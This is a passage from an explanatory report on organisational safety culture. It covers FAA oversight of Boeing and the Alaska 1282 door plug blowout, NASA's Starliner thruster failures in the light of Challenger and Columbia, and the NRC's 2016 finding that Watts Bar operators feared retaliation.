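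Pressure could also come from the regulator. FAA employees described cases in which their managers, without consulting unit members or the FAA team overseeing them, had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both. A unit member who resists a Boeing manager on the FAA's behalf needs to know that the FAA will back the decision.

The panel also looked at how Boeing set executive pay. Product safety made up five percentage points of the company score for the 2022 annual bonus, a third of the 15% given to operational performance. The final score was 116%, so product safety contributed about 4% of the award, or roughly $43,000 of a $1 million bonus. By comparison, safety had a 10% weight in the Texas City bonus plan. The comparison is rough because Boeing's long-term awards also required executives to complete safety training, and its board could consider safety when judging individuals.

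Several other findings concerned expertise. Experienced unit members were leaving, and Boeing was not doing enough to replace them. Unit members outside the main Washington state factories felt less supported. Pilots had no consistent way to raise safety concerns with the most senior decision-makers. Earlier reorganisations and job cuts had weakened Boeing's expertise in human factors (designing aircraft around how pilots actually behave), and the company was still rebuilding it.

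The panel acknowledged that it used mainly qualitative methods. It did not report how many employees distrusted Speak Up or feared retaliation, and it did not ask staff at another manufacturer the same questions. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. Still, the interviews and surveys both indicated that employees knew little about the system, and the findings on pay and investigations are based on Boeing's management structure as well as on what employees felt.

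Boeing said it had taken "important steps" to encourage employees to speak up and had more work to do, Fortune reported. In a September 2024 statement on its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA said it agreed with all 53 recommendations and was tracking each one.

### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX at about 14,800 feet as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills the space for an optional exit. The pilots landed safely. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the seats beside the hole happened to be empty.

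Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. On September 18, 2023, somebody at its factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug so that workers could repair nearby rivets. Somebody closed it the next day without replacing the four bolts that stopped it from sliding upwards. During later flights the plug moved up by fractions of an inch until it came free. Pilots could not have seen the movement in a routine preflight check.

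Boeing's rules should have caught the mistake. Anyone who disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted had to create a removal record, which triggered an inspection after the part was put back. Nobody created a record for the door plug, so it wasn't inspected. No one with experience of opening or closing door plugs was on duty at the relevant times, and none of the staff the NTSB interviewed said they knew who had opened it.

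The missing record was an example of a long-standing problem. Boeing's written instruction on removing parts was more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than guidance on when to create a record. Boeing and the FAA had received many warnings about it.

| Warning | Period | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 16 compliance problems involving the instruction, eight of them on the 737 line | 2018–2023 | Boeing updated documents and training, and the FAA accepted its fixes |
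| Internal audits of the 737 line finding an unauthorised removal and poor identification of removed parts | November 2021 and October 2022 | Audits like these prompted some of the 11 major revisions of the instruction between 2013 and 2023 |
| 35 Speak Up reports about the instruction | January 2019–April 2024 | Boeing had closed 25 by April 2024 and was still investigating 10 |
| Experienced workers saying that new employees needed more training | By early 2023 | Boeing began a risk assessment of training, unfinished when it built the aircraft |
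| Data showing recurring problems with removals | June 2023 | Boeing began a risk assessment of removals, also unfinished |

Employees reported the problem through Speak Up, a portal they distrusted, although some of the 35 reports may date from after the accident. Auditors found the same problem independently, and senior leaders knew about it. The table therefore does not support the simple explanation that Boeing knew nothing because frightened workers kept quiet. The warnings did not lead to an adequate fix in time. One executive told investigators that when people did not follow the instruction, Boeing tried to clarify it or add information, which made it steadily more complex.

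Boeing's workforce had also become less experienced. Production of the 737 fell below 10 aircraft a month during the pandemic, and Boeing lost many experienced people. Production had returned to about 30 to 38 a month before the accident, with many new workers who had no manufacturing experience. Ten years earlier, nearly half of employees had more than 10 years' experience, but by the time of the investigation 25–30% did. Under a safety management system, a company should assess such changes before they cause trouble, but Boeing's senior vice-president of quality was not aware that anyone had done so.

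#### What the accident board concluded

The NTSB found that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that the FAA's ineffective oversight had contributed to the door plug blowout. In its final report, the board called Boeing's voluntary safety management system "immature" and said it lacked formal FAA oversight and had not identified the risk in advance. The board used the stronger word "inadequate" in its news release, *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). Boeing had not yet extended the system fully to the 737 production line and aimed to do so in 2025, a decade after its promise.

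Investigators interviewed 15 people who worked on that line, including managers and some contractors. None could say what a safety management system was. Most thought "safety culture" meant preventing injuries at work, the same confusion between personal and process safety that had misled BP's managers at Texas City.

Their accounts of speaking up were mixed. Most were comfortable taking concerns to their manager, few had used Speak Up or similar programmes, and most did not consider deadline pressure excessive. But a few feared that a report would reflect badly on them. The leader of a team that worked on doors doubted that the reporting systems were anonymous. After the accident, as Boeing tried to find out who had opened the plug, the team leader also felt exposed to reprisals. The NTSB observed that such an atmosphere would make anyone who knew more about the plug's opening less likely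 to say so.

The NTSB could not tell from fifteen interviews whether fear was common in a workforce of thousands, so it wrote a safety culture survey to send to Boeing staff on October 1, 2024. The machinists went on strike about two weeks before that date and stayed out for seven weeks. In December the board dropped the survey because it judged that the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023. It concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture, including whether there had been harmful pressure on the production line, and recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel to review the safety culture of Boeing's commercial aircraft business.

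### What the FAA did with reports of pressure

The DOT Office of Inspector General found that by October 2024 the FAA had audited Boeing's safety management system only once, in June 2021. The FAA auditors suggested improvements but recorded no violations. The FAA therefore did not notice that Boeing kept the findings from its manufacturing quality system separate from the safety management system, even though Boeing had promised in 2015 to learn from such violations. Boeing representatives told the inspector general's auditors that the two systems did not connect.

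The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its own rules required 54. Inspectors largely chose what to look at and usually inspected during weekday first shifts, and their software could not easily show whether a problem had occurred before. At least three times, they accepted a supplier's explanation that repeated violations came from "institutionalized inertia", then approved changes to inspections instead of asking how the supplier would change its culture.

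A 2022 FAA notice required Boeing to report allegations that someone had interfered with a unit member. Until Boeing changed its procedures in June 2023, it took almost six months on average to report an allegation. It then reported them within seven days, but left out details that the FAA needed to judge whether Boeing's investigation was sound. Of 34 allegations that the auditors reviewed, the FAA had closed 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days, by which time the aircraft in question had probably been flying for months.

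In August 2023 FAA officials nonetheless asked to let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates. The managers behind the request did not know about the open investigations into pressure. The official who drafted it cited a steady improvement in quality. But the inspector general's auditors analysed the official's data and found that the average number of problems per final 737 inspection had risen by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. Inspectors may have become better at spotting problems, but the data did not show that quality had improved. Workers at Renton opened the door plug in September 2023, and senior officials had not approved the request when the plug blew out.

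### Fines, reforms and the return of certification

The FAA has twice proposed fines over pressure on members of Boeing's delegation unit. In August 2020 it proposed $1.25 million in penalties, alleging that managers at Boeing's South Carolina plant had interfered with members or put undue pressure on them (FAA, 2020). Most of that sum was for how Boeing had structured the unit.

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed another $3.1 million in fines, the most the law allowed, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one violation, a Boeing employee outside the delegation unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The unit member had already found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The proposed fines also covered hundreds of quality violations at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, and two unairworthy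 aircraft that Boeing presented for certification.

This episode happened at least two years after Boeing reorganised the delegation unit to prevent such interference. It is also evidence that one unit member was willing to find against the company under pressure, and that the FAA eventually heard about it. According to Michigan Public (2025), Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed penalty and pointed to the safety and quality plan it introduced in 2024 under FAA oversight.

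That plan followed an admission by Boeing's chief financial officer, after the door plug accident, that for years the company had put moving aircraft through the factory ahead of "getting it done right". Boeing stopped work so that production workers could discuss safety and quality, and it used their complaints about training and the removal process in its risk assessments. Boeing and the FAA also chose six measures of the factory's health, including employee proficiency, hours of rework per aircraft and the amount of unfinished work when an aircraft left the factory. Worsening results on any of them would trigger corrective action. These measures are much closer than a count of completed training courses to the leading indicators that BP lacked at Texas City. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that in June 2025 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, credited Boeing's new chief executive,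 Kelly Ortberg, with improving safety but said more remained to be done.

The FAA renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years in May 2025. On September 26, two weeks after proposing the fines, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. The agency also committed to observing whether employees felt safe reporting problems, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*.

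The alternating weeks gave the FAA a comparison it had lacked in 2023. If unit members were letting faults through, they should have recorded fewer problems in their weeks than FAA inspectors did in theirs. After eight months the two sets of findings were comparable, and on July 20, 2026, Boeing regained the authority to certify all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026). Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that over the previous year the agency had also raised the limit on 737 MAX production, which it imposed after the door plug accident, from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

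The comparison is good evidence that unit members were inspecting properly under those conditions, but weaker evidence of what they will do when FAA inspectors no longer take every other week and only the unit member has noticed a fault in a late aircraft. The FAA's announcement gave no figures for the findings and no data on whether employees felt safe reporting problems. The agency said it would continue to assess Boeing's safety culture, but by December 2026 there was no obvious public sign that it had convened the independent panel the NTSB wanted.

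The FAA has overseen some design work more closely. When it approved the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other safety-critical areas. In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general opened a new audit of the FAA's oversight of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

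## NASA and Starliner: dissent inside an agency built to hear it

Starliner is a capsule Boeing built for NASA to carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station. The FAA's expert panel left it out of its review of Boeing. NASA had earlier lost two space shuttles after managers set aside engineers' warnings. After the second accident, it made some of its engineers independent of the programmes they check and wrote a procedure for recording dissent. Both measures were in place in June 2024, when thrusters failed on Starliner's first flight with astronauts.

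### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. They did not want to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous flight, and the forecast was much colder. NASA managers attacked their analysis. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk privately. During the break, one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

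In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the launch to a gradual acceptance of risk. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Engineers had seen that hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights, beginning in 1981. They studied the damage, concluded that the joint still had enough margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, slightly worse damage on later flights looked acceptable too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and it did not require anyone to break a rule or hide anything. The engineers who objected the evening before the launch were arguing against a conclusion that their own company had certified many times.

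Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Foam had come off on most earlier flights for which NASA had pictures, and managers had begun treating the damage as something to repair between missions. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but the mission's managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, 2003, and its seven astronauts died. Like Thiokol's engineers before them, the engineers had been made to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that managers should have had to prove it was safe.

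### What NASA changed after Columbia

The board thought that a manager who answers for a programme's cost and schedule should not also decide when to waive its safety requirements. It recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers funded from outside the programme who would be responsible for the technical requirements and rule on every request for a waiver. NASA now has such authorities for engineering, safety and astronauts' health. In principle they are stronger than a safety committee that only advises, because a programme manager cannot grant a waiver alone.

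In 2003 NASA also opened an Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists run their own tests on problems in any programme. Under rules NASA set out later, staff who disagree with a decision can say so and support it anyway, or file a formal dissent. The dissenter and the decision-maker then write down the facts and their positions and take them to the next level of management, and if necessary up to the administrator, who runs the agency.

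NASA also had an outside check. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968 to advise NASA and Congress on safety. The panel's work includes reviewing the results of NASA's annual safety culture survey.

### Thrusters that failed on every flight

NASA retired the shuttle in 2011. In 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts for new capsules with two companies, $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX, so that astronauts could still fly if one design was late or grounded. SpaceX first carried a crew in 2020. Boeing was still testing its capsule in 2024, and by 2025 its extra costs had passed $2 billion, most of which it had to absorb, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

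Starliner's thrusters, the small engines that steer it, had given trouble from the start, and so had other parts of its propulsion system.

| When | What went wrong | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2019 | Tests indicated that the thrusters might get hotter than the limits Boeing had qualified them for | NASA and Boeing had still not resolved this by 2024 |
| December 2019, first flight, no crew | A clock error made the thrusters fire too much; ten failed, and the capsule could not reach the station | NASA declared a "high visibility close call" (a serious near miss) and planned to assess Boeing's workplace culture |
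| August 2021, launch countdown | 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut | Boeing replaced the service module, which holds most of the propulsion system, and launched nine months later |
| May 2022, second flight, no crew | Three thrusters failed | The capsule reached the station, and NASA prepared to fly a crew |
| Weeks before the June 2024 launch | Engineers found a helium leak and a lack of required backups for the engine burn that brings the capsule home | NASA and Boeing launched anyway |

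Engineers found the last two problems only because the rocket had gone back to its hangar for an unrelated repair, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*. The lack of backups dated from early in Starliner's development.

Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, criticised the earlier investigations in a letter to staff quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026). He wrote that they had often stopped at the immediate cause, applied a fix, or accepted a failure as unexplained, and that some of the diagnoses were wrong. This could easily have happened after the first flight. The clock error had made the thrusters work far harder than planned, so people could blame the clock for all ten failures and ask less about the thrusters.

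NASA formally accepted the risk of thruster problems on the crewed flight. An investigation team it later chartered wrote that NASA had done so without resolving the heat problem, "effectively mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact of the thermal risks" (quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*).

Much of this fits Vaughan's account. The thrusters failed, the capsule landed safely, and the next flight went ahead with the underlying problem unsolved. But Thiokol's engineers had studied their damaged seals closely for years, whereas NASA's often lacked the data to judge Starliner. NASA was buying a service, so it examined Boeing's design less closely than it would have examined its own. This limits an independent technical authority, which can refuse a waiver only if it knows that the hardware needs one. The investigators named NASA's hands-off approach as a root cause,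 along with Boeing's inadequate systems engineering and a culture in NASA's commercial crew programme that accepted more risk in order to have two successful suppliers.

### Always a few months from launch

In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months, about two-thirds of the time, within six months of a scheduled launch date. Isaacman cited more than thirty scheduled launch attempts and wrote of "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". According to the investigators' summary, quoted in SpaceQ (2026), being constantly close to launch also "dictated a restrictive risk reduction initiative".

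An invented example shows how that can happen without anyone deciding to neglect safety. Engineers want to redesign a valve, which will take a year, but the launch is four months away. Managers choose a quicker fix to avoid an eight-month delay. The launch then slips by a few months at a time for three years. The redesign would have fit in that time, but whenever managers met, the next launch date seemed too close to allow it.

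The pressure at NASA came from the purpose of the commercial crew programme, whereas at Texas City it came partly from a bonus formula. Witnesses routinely told investigators that they believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

### The docking and the meetings that followed

Starliner launched on June 5, 2024, carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on a flight planned to last eight to 14 days. Five thrusters shut down as it approached the International Space Station, leaving the capsule unable to move forward and with only limited control over where it pointed. Controllers recovered four of the five, and it docked. Investigators thought the most probable cause of the shutdowns was that some of the oxidiser had turned to vapour and Teflon seals in the valves had deformed, restricting the flow.

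The investigators praised the decision to continue docking, because backing away or heading straight home might have made the failures worse. In *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on the safety panel, recalled the worry that unless the crew and controllers regained some control, they might be unable to dock or return safely, and NASA could lose the crew.

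For the rest of the summer, engineers tested thrusters on the ground while NASA and Boeing argued about how to bring the astronauts home. Gizmodo recounted that officials from both organisations kept saying publicly that the pair could return on Starliner.

The investigators later interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers. Several brought up the conduct of the meetings without being asked. "There was yelling in meetings," one recalled, and another called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". The management team published no agenda, so people felt they had to attend every meeting in case it settled the crew's return. Technical teams complained that they had too little time to analyse the data between meetings.

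Those who doubted Starliner met resistance. Interviewees said managers at Boeing and in NASA's programme presented data too optimistically, and some saw the presentations as lobbying. One said that arguing the other side felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Columbia board had objected to the same reversal of the burden of proof two decades earlier.

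NASA staff outside the programme felt shut out of important decisions, while people inside it felt overwhelmed by outside advice. Mistrust between NASA and Boeing grew, partly because people believed data was being shared selectively. Isaacman blamed senior leaders for not stepping in to turn the discussion back to safety, and told reporters this failure went "right up to the administrator of NASA", then Bill Nelson.

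Respondents to the investigators' survey gave teamwork and organisation low ratings, which is consistent with the interviews. The interviews alone may overstate the conflict, because people remember the arguments of a failed mission more vividly than those of a successful one, and meetings about a crew in a damaged capsule would be tense anywhere. The investigators also found that crew safety was the main subject of discussion throughout.

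These problems differ from those in Boeing's aircraft factories, where workers doubted that the reporting portal was anonymous. NASA's engineers could object openly in front of people with authority.

### Whether the dissent got through

NASA decided in August 2024 to bring Starliner back without its crew. The capsule landed in New Mexico in September, and Wilmore and Williams returned unhurt on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, about nine months after they left Earth. According to Michigan Public (2026), the investigators called the mission "ultimately successful in preserving crew safety". NASA chose the option that most embarrassed its own programme and its supplier, which is good evidence that the objections carried weight.

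During the descent another thruster failed, this time in the crew module, the part that returns to Earth. Only one thruster was left to control one axis of movement, and the investigators wrote that losing it would have killed a crew. The failure supports the decision to send the capsule home empty, and the doubters were right that nobody understood the spacecraft well enough to put people in it. But the summer's argument had been about thrusters in the service module, and the leading theory for the new failure was corrosion.

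The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was impressed at first. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) described "immense internal and external pressures" on the commercial crew programme and concluded that the episode had highlighted NASA's "strong cultural foundation" for judging risks to the crew. That is a fair reading of the final decision, but it is much harder to apply to the decision to launch.

By June 2024, people who could act on the thrusters' record knew about it, had discussed the risk and had formally accepted it. In the Challenger case, by contrast, the officials who approved the launch had never heard the objection. The Starliner risk was accepted partly because NASA misunderstood the problem, and a better route for dissent would not have corrected a wrong diagnosis that most people believed. But schedule and the wish to keep a second supplier also affected the judgement. NASA has acknowledged,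 in Isaacman's words, that it let the goal of having two providers "influence engineering and operational decisions", especially during and just after the mission.

Returning the capsule empty was also an easier decision than cancelling the launch would have been. The astronauts could wait safely on the station while engineers ran tests, and could then return home with SpaceX. The policy of having two suppliers encouraged managers to accept risks to keep Boeing in the programme, but it also gave them an alternative when they finally had to reject Boeing's spacecraft. An engineer who objects when no alternative exists is asking managers to give up the whole objective, and will probably need much stronger evidence to persuade them.

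Another weakness of NASA's dissent procedure was that it relied on everyone knowing who made each decision, because a formal dissent goes from that person to their superior. The investigators found overlapping roles among the commercial crew programme, the station programme and Boeing, and the safety panel concluded that it had been unclear for too long who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide.

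### Twenty months before NASA declared a mishap

The panel attributed much of this confusion to NASA's failure to declare a mishap. NASA's most serious category, Type A, covers any event that costs $2 million or more in damage and mission failure, destroys a crewed spacecraft, or involves an unexpected loss of controlled flight, with some exceptions. The category is associated with Challenger and Columbia, but Isaacman mentioned that it also covered a recent wheels-up landing by a NASA research aircraft in which nobody was hurt. Starliner had lost control near the station, and Isaacman put the cost at about $200 million, a hundred times the threshold.

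NASA declared neither a mishap nor a close call during Starliner's crewed test flight, although in 2020 it had announced that it would classify the first test flight, which carried no astronauts, as a high visibility close call. Isaacman wrote that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the failure to declare a mishap after the crewed flight.

A Type A mishap requires an independent investigation, but without that label the commercial crew programme at first investigated itself. NASA chartered the independent team only in February 2025, five months after the capsule landed. The missing label also kept the event out of the agency's mishap database, where engineers on other programmes could have learned from it. Precourt argued that declaring a mishap soon after the docking would have made it much clearer who was to decide on the crew's return.

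By its next annual report, the safety panel had become much more critical. It wrote that the failure to declare a mishap "weakened the institutional learning process" and had contradicted the intent of NASA's own rules, according to SpaceQ. It recommended rewriting those rules to require a prompt declaration after any event that threatens a crew or spacecraft. This is a better remedy than asking managers to be more candid, because they had an interest in not declaring a mishap. The change would take that choice away from them, though somebody would still have to decide whether an event had threatened the crew.

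NASA declared the Type A mishap on February 19, 2026, the day it published the investigators' report with some redactions and more than 20 months after the docking. Isaacman was criticising decisions made before he led NASA, and he had earlier paid for and flown on two missions in SpaceX's capsule. But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, before he took office, so he cannot have shaped its findings.

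### Boeing's response and NASA's new managers

Boeing did not dispute the findings. In its statement, it thanked NASA and said it had made "substantial progress" on the technical problems in the 18 months since the flight and had "driven significant cultural changes across the team". It gave no examples of those changes and did not address the criticism of its leaders.

Isaacman had promised "leadership accountability", and a week after he published the report, NASA replaced the two managers most directly responsible. Ken Bowersox, the head of space operations, retired. He had been living on the space station when Columbia broke up, so he knew better than most what can happen when warnings are ignored. Steve Stich, who ran the commercial crew programme, moved to the lunar lander programme. Their deputies took over as acting heads.

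Isaacman praised Bowersox's record, and NASA's press release did not mention Stich or link the changes to Starliner. An engineer who had struggled to raise dissent in 2024 could guess why the managers had left, but NASA had not told staff which conduct it would no longer accept.

NASA also has fewer people to question its suppliers. The safety panel warned that experienced staff had left throughout 2025 and that the workforce would shrink to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest size since 1960. Isaacman has said he wants to bring some outsourced engineering back into the agency.

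Isaacman still wants two suppliers. In September 2026 NASA announced that it would take up options for two more Starliner flights, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). In February, NASA managers were still talking of an uncrewed flight as early as April 2026 and perhaps a crewed one by the end of the year. By October NASA had scheduled the uncrewed flight for January 2027 and did not expect to fly a crew until 2028, according to Emily B's *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026). Boeing has altered the service module to keep the thrusters cooler and will finish redesigning their valves after the uncrewed flight. Isaacman has said that no astronauts will fly on Starliner until engineers have understood and corrected the causes of the failures.

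## Watts Bar nuclear plant: a regulator that acts on fear of reporting

At NASA, the managers who decided how to treat dissent also wanted Starliner to succeed. Workers at American nuclear plants can take a safety concern to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors but runs none of them. The NRC also checks whether workers are willing to raise concerns. In March 2016, though there had been no accident, it told the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, that operators at its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee were afraid to raise concerns.

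### How the NRC looks for fear

The NRC defines a safety-conscious work environment as one in which employees feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers and with the NRC "without fear of retaliation". The agency issued guidance on this in 2005 and a wider policy statement on safety culture in 2011. According to the National Academies, the International Atomic Energy Agency's list of safety culture traits is a modest rewording of that statement. When a plant falls short of the policy's expectations, the NRC usually asks it for a plan. But NRC regulations forbid employers to punish staff for raising safety concerns, for example by dismissing them or changing their pay, and the agency can fine a company that does.

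Workers can report to the NRC through a hotline, by e-mail or in person to the resident inspectors stationed at their plant. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* counted 261 allegations that year about reactors, other users of radioactive material and their suppliers. Over five years, the agency confirmed about 22% of the concerns about reactors.

The NRC defines a chilling effect as occurring when an event or decision makes workers think their employer discourages them from raising safety concerns. If the effect spreads to several people, such as a whole shift crew, the plant has a chilled work environment. Both definitions depend on what workers perceive, so the NRC can find a chilled work environment without proving that any manager retaliated.

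Inspectors watch the number of allegations from people on site, because a large number may mean that workers distrust the plant's own channels, though it may also mean that they are comfortable reporting. In 2020 the NRC looked closely at the construction site for two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, because of its many allegations, and concluded that workers there were not hesitant to raise concerns, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2020*. The agency therefore also interviews staff, and it has a dedicated procedure for following up on suspected fear, which inspectors used at Watts Bar (NRC 2017). The NRC's manual lists behaviour that can discourage workers from raising concerns even if nobody loses a job or pay, such as dealing with concerns slowly, praising people for raising few of them, putting too much emphasis on schedules, or sending those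 who speak up for psychological counselling.

### A reactor start-up in November 2015

On November 11, 2015, operators at Watts Bar were restarting a reactor after refuelling. Water expands as a reactor heats up, so operators normally drain the surplus through a line called letdown. This keeps the water at the right level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the cooling system's pressure. The normal line was not in operation that day, but staff at the Outage Control Center, which coordinated the work, wanted to keep heating the reactor with only a backup line. Neither they nor the operators had the training or written instructions to do this reliably.

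The shift manager told the operators to proceed, and the water level began rising out of control. They stopped the rise without following written procedures, and nobody properly recorded the event in the control room log. The NRC said in its notice of violations, *Tennessee Valley Authority* (2020), that the episode had no actual consequences but could have had significant ones in other circumstances.

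Many operators told the NRC that senior managers expected control room staff to show that a scheduled operation was unsafe or against procedure before stopping or delaying it. Engineers who doubted Challenger, Columbia and Starliner faced the same reversal of the burden of proof. But the senior operators at Watts Bar held individual NRC licences and were responsible for directing the reactor.

TVA's own Office of the Inspector General also investigated, and hired NTD Consulting Group to review more than 400 interviews with staff. It reported the results in *Request for Final Action* (2017). One employee recalled a meeting of about 100 people before the refuelling, where a senior manager asked whether anyone doubted that they could finish in 30 days and said that anyone who did should leave. At the same meeting, an executive said that operators could no longer use their "pocket veto" and would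 have to follow the schedule. A maintenance worker described a manager who routinely threatened to fire everyone and bring in another company.

Investigators chose whom to interview, so these accounts do not show how common such treatment was. Better evidence comes from early 2016, when two outside consultants interviewed 45 randomly selected members of the operating crews. All 45 said they would raise a safety concern with their immediate supervisor or someone more senior. But a third were not confident that they could raise a safety or quality concern without retaliation, and 38% said they had personally experienced a negative reaction to a concern. They rated their trust in their unit supervisors at 4.9 out of five, in the plant manager at 2.6 and in the site vice-president at 1.91.

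The consultants also found that 79% felt comfortable questioning a decision by the Outage Control Center or site management, but the comments showed that they would do as they were told if the center pushed back. Several said that operators who used to push back at "a level 10" would now do so only at level 1. A survey limited to whether people felt free to speak would not have revealed this.

On January 11, 2016, managers took a senior reactor operator off shift shortly after the operator had raised a safety concern. They attributed the decision to a performance problem from more than three weeks earlier. TVA's internal investigation found no retaliation, but NTD and one of the outside consultants thought it was a clear case of retaliation. Colleagues saw the removal as punishment. A 2009 NRC order required TVA to review any proposed action against an employee, including whether the workforce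 might see even a legitimate action as retaliation. TVA failed to do this properly at Watts Bar from November 2014 to August 2016, according to NRC (2017).

### Why the employee concerns programme failed

Watts Bar already had an internal reporting channel, the employee concerns programme. But in December 2015 someone took a concern about the work environment to the NRC, and in January 2016 someone, possibly the same person, called the inspector general's hotline. When TVA later interviewed 15 first-line supervisors, 12 did not see the programme as a way to raise concerns. Eleven of those 12 preferred the inspector general, whom they trusted to keep them anonymous and who did not answer to the nuclear division's managers.

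TVA had known for some time that staff were dissatisfied. A 2013 survey placed Watts Bar in the bottom tenth of the industry for its safety-conscious work environment. Staff added 1,203 comments, 82% of them negative, and the survey firm listed the concerns programme as needing attention. TVA wrote an improvement plan. In 2015 it switched to a survey firm with no nuclear experience, then cited the new results as evidence of improvement. Its quality auditors had not examined the concerns programme at Watts Bar since 2013.

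The programme was also too close to management to deliver bad news. It had hired the two consultants who interviewed the operating crews, but TVA OIG found that programme staff removed the term "chilled work environment" from the consultants' report, except where it quoted an informant. Programme staff also wrote the executive summary and used "degraded work environment", which has no regulatory meaning. Members of the team that later investigated the causes for TVA gave eight different definitions of that phrase. NTD concluded that instructions from TVA's lawyers allowed the programme to find that a workplace was not chilled, but not that it was. Three of the four programme employees whom the inspector general interviewed did not feel safe raising concerns themselves.

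The NRC's power over the plant also gave managers a reason to hide problems. In 2015 TVA was preparing to start a second reactor at Watts Bar when an internal team investigated failures in the fire protection programme and blamed a weak safety culture. A team member recalled that three of the site's leaders worried that the NRC would not license the new reactor if it learned of the finding. The final report blamed "organizational behaviors" instead. At the site vice-president's request, TVA also dropped a plan to change the behaviour of the site's leaders.

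### The letter and what inspectors found afterwards

The NRC sent its letter on March 23, 2016, a little over four months after the start-up. The FAA took much longer over allegations of interference at Boeing, although settling an individual case is harder than issuing a letter. In *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016), the NRC said it had found no serious safety violations, but concluded that operators feared retaliation and that people outside the control room had exerted undue influence on them. It also said that managers had not fully acted on opportunities to see the problem through the concerns programme and other sources. The NRC asked TVA to obtain an assessment by people independent of the operations department, check other departments, find a way to measure whether its remedies worked, and tell staff about the letter.

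TVA replied within a month with 51 actions, 25 of which it had already completed. It blamed the chilled environment largely on middle managers who had communicated new policies badly, and in May it told the NRC that the problem was confined to operations. TVA's own interviews had suggested that the problem extended beyond operations. Only 55% of maintenance staff and 34% of security staff believed that they could raise any problem without retaliation. Some maintenance workers refused to answer, and one flipped a name badge over a shoulder to avoid being identified.

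NRC inspectors returned that September and found that conditions in operations had improved but several other groups had substantial weaknesses. They told TVA it was still not meeting the commission's expectations. In March 2017 they reported that TVA had failed to carry out the 2009 order at Watts Bar and had given the NRC inaccurate information about its response to the letter.

The NRC had issued the 2009 order after it found that managers at TVA's Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had demoted a mechanic for raising a safety concern. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised nuclear regulation, acknowledged that TVA had written the required procedure, but pointed out in *Tennessee Valley Authority's Nuclear Safety Culture Déjà vu* (2017) that TVA had not carried out several of the measures at Watts Bar. TVA's compliance with an order about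 fear of retaliation had therefore been symbolic, and the NRC did not discover this until more than six years after issuing the order. In July 2017, after mediation, TVA agreed to a second order with an extensive list of corrective actions.

### Retaliation findings and fines

The NRC did not propose fines until 2020, and most of them did not survive.

| Proposed | Reason | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
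| August 2020 | Retaliation against two former TVA employees who had raised concerns about a chilled work environment | $606,942 | NRC withdrew the whole case in November 2021 |
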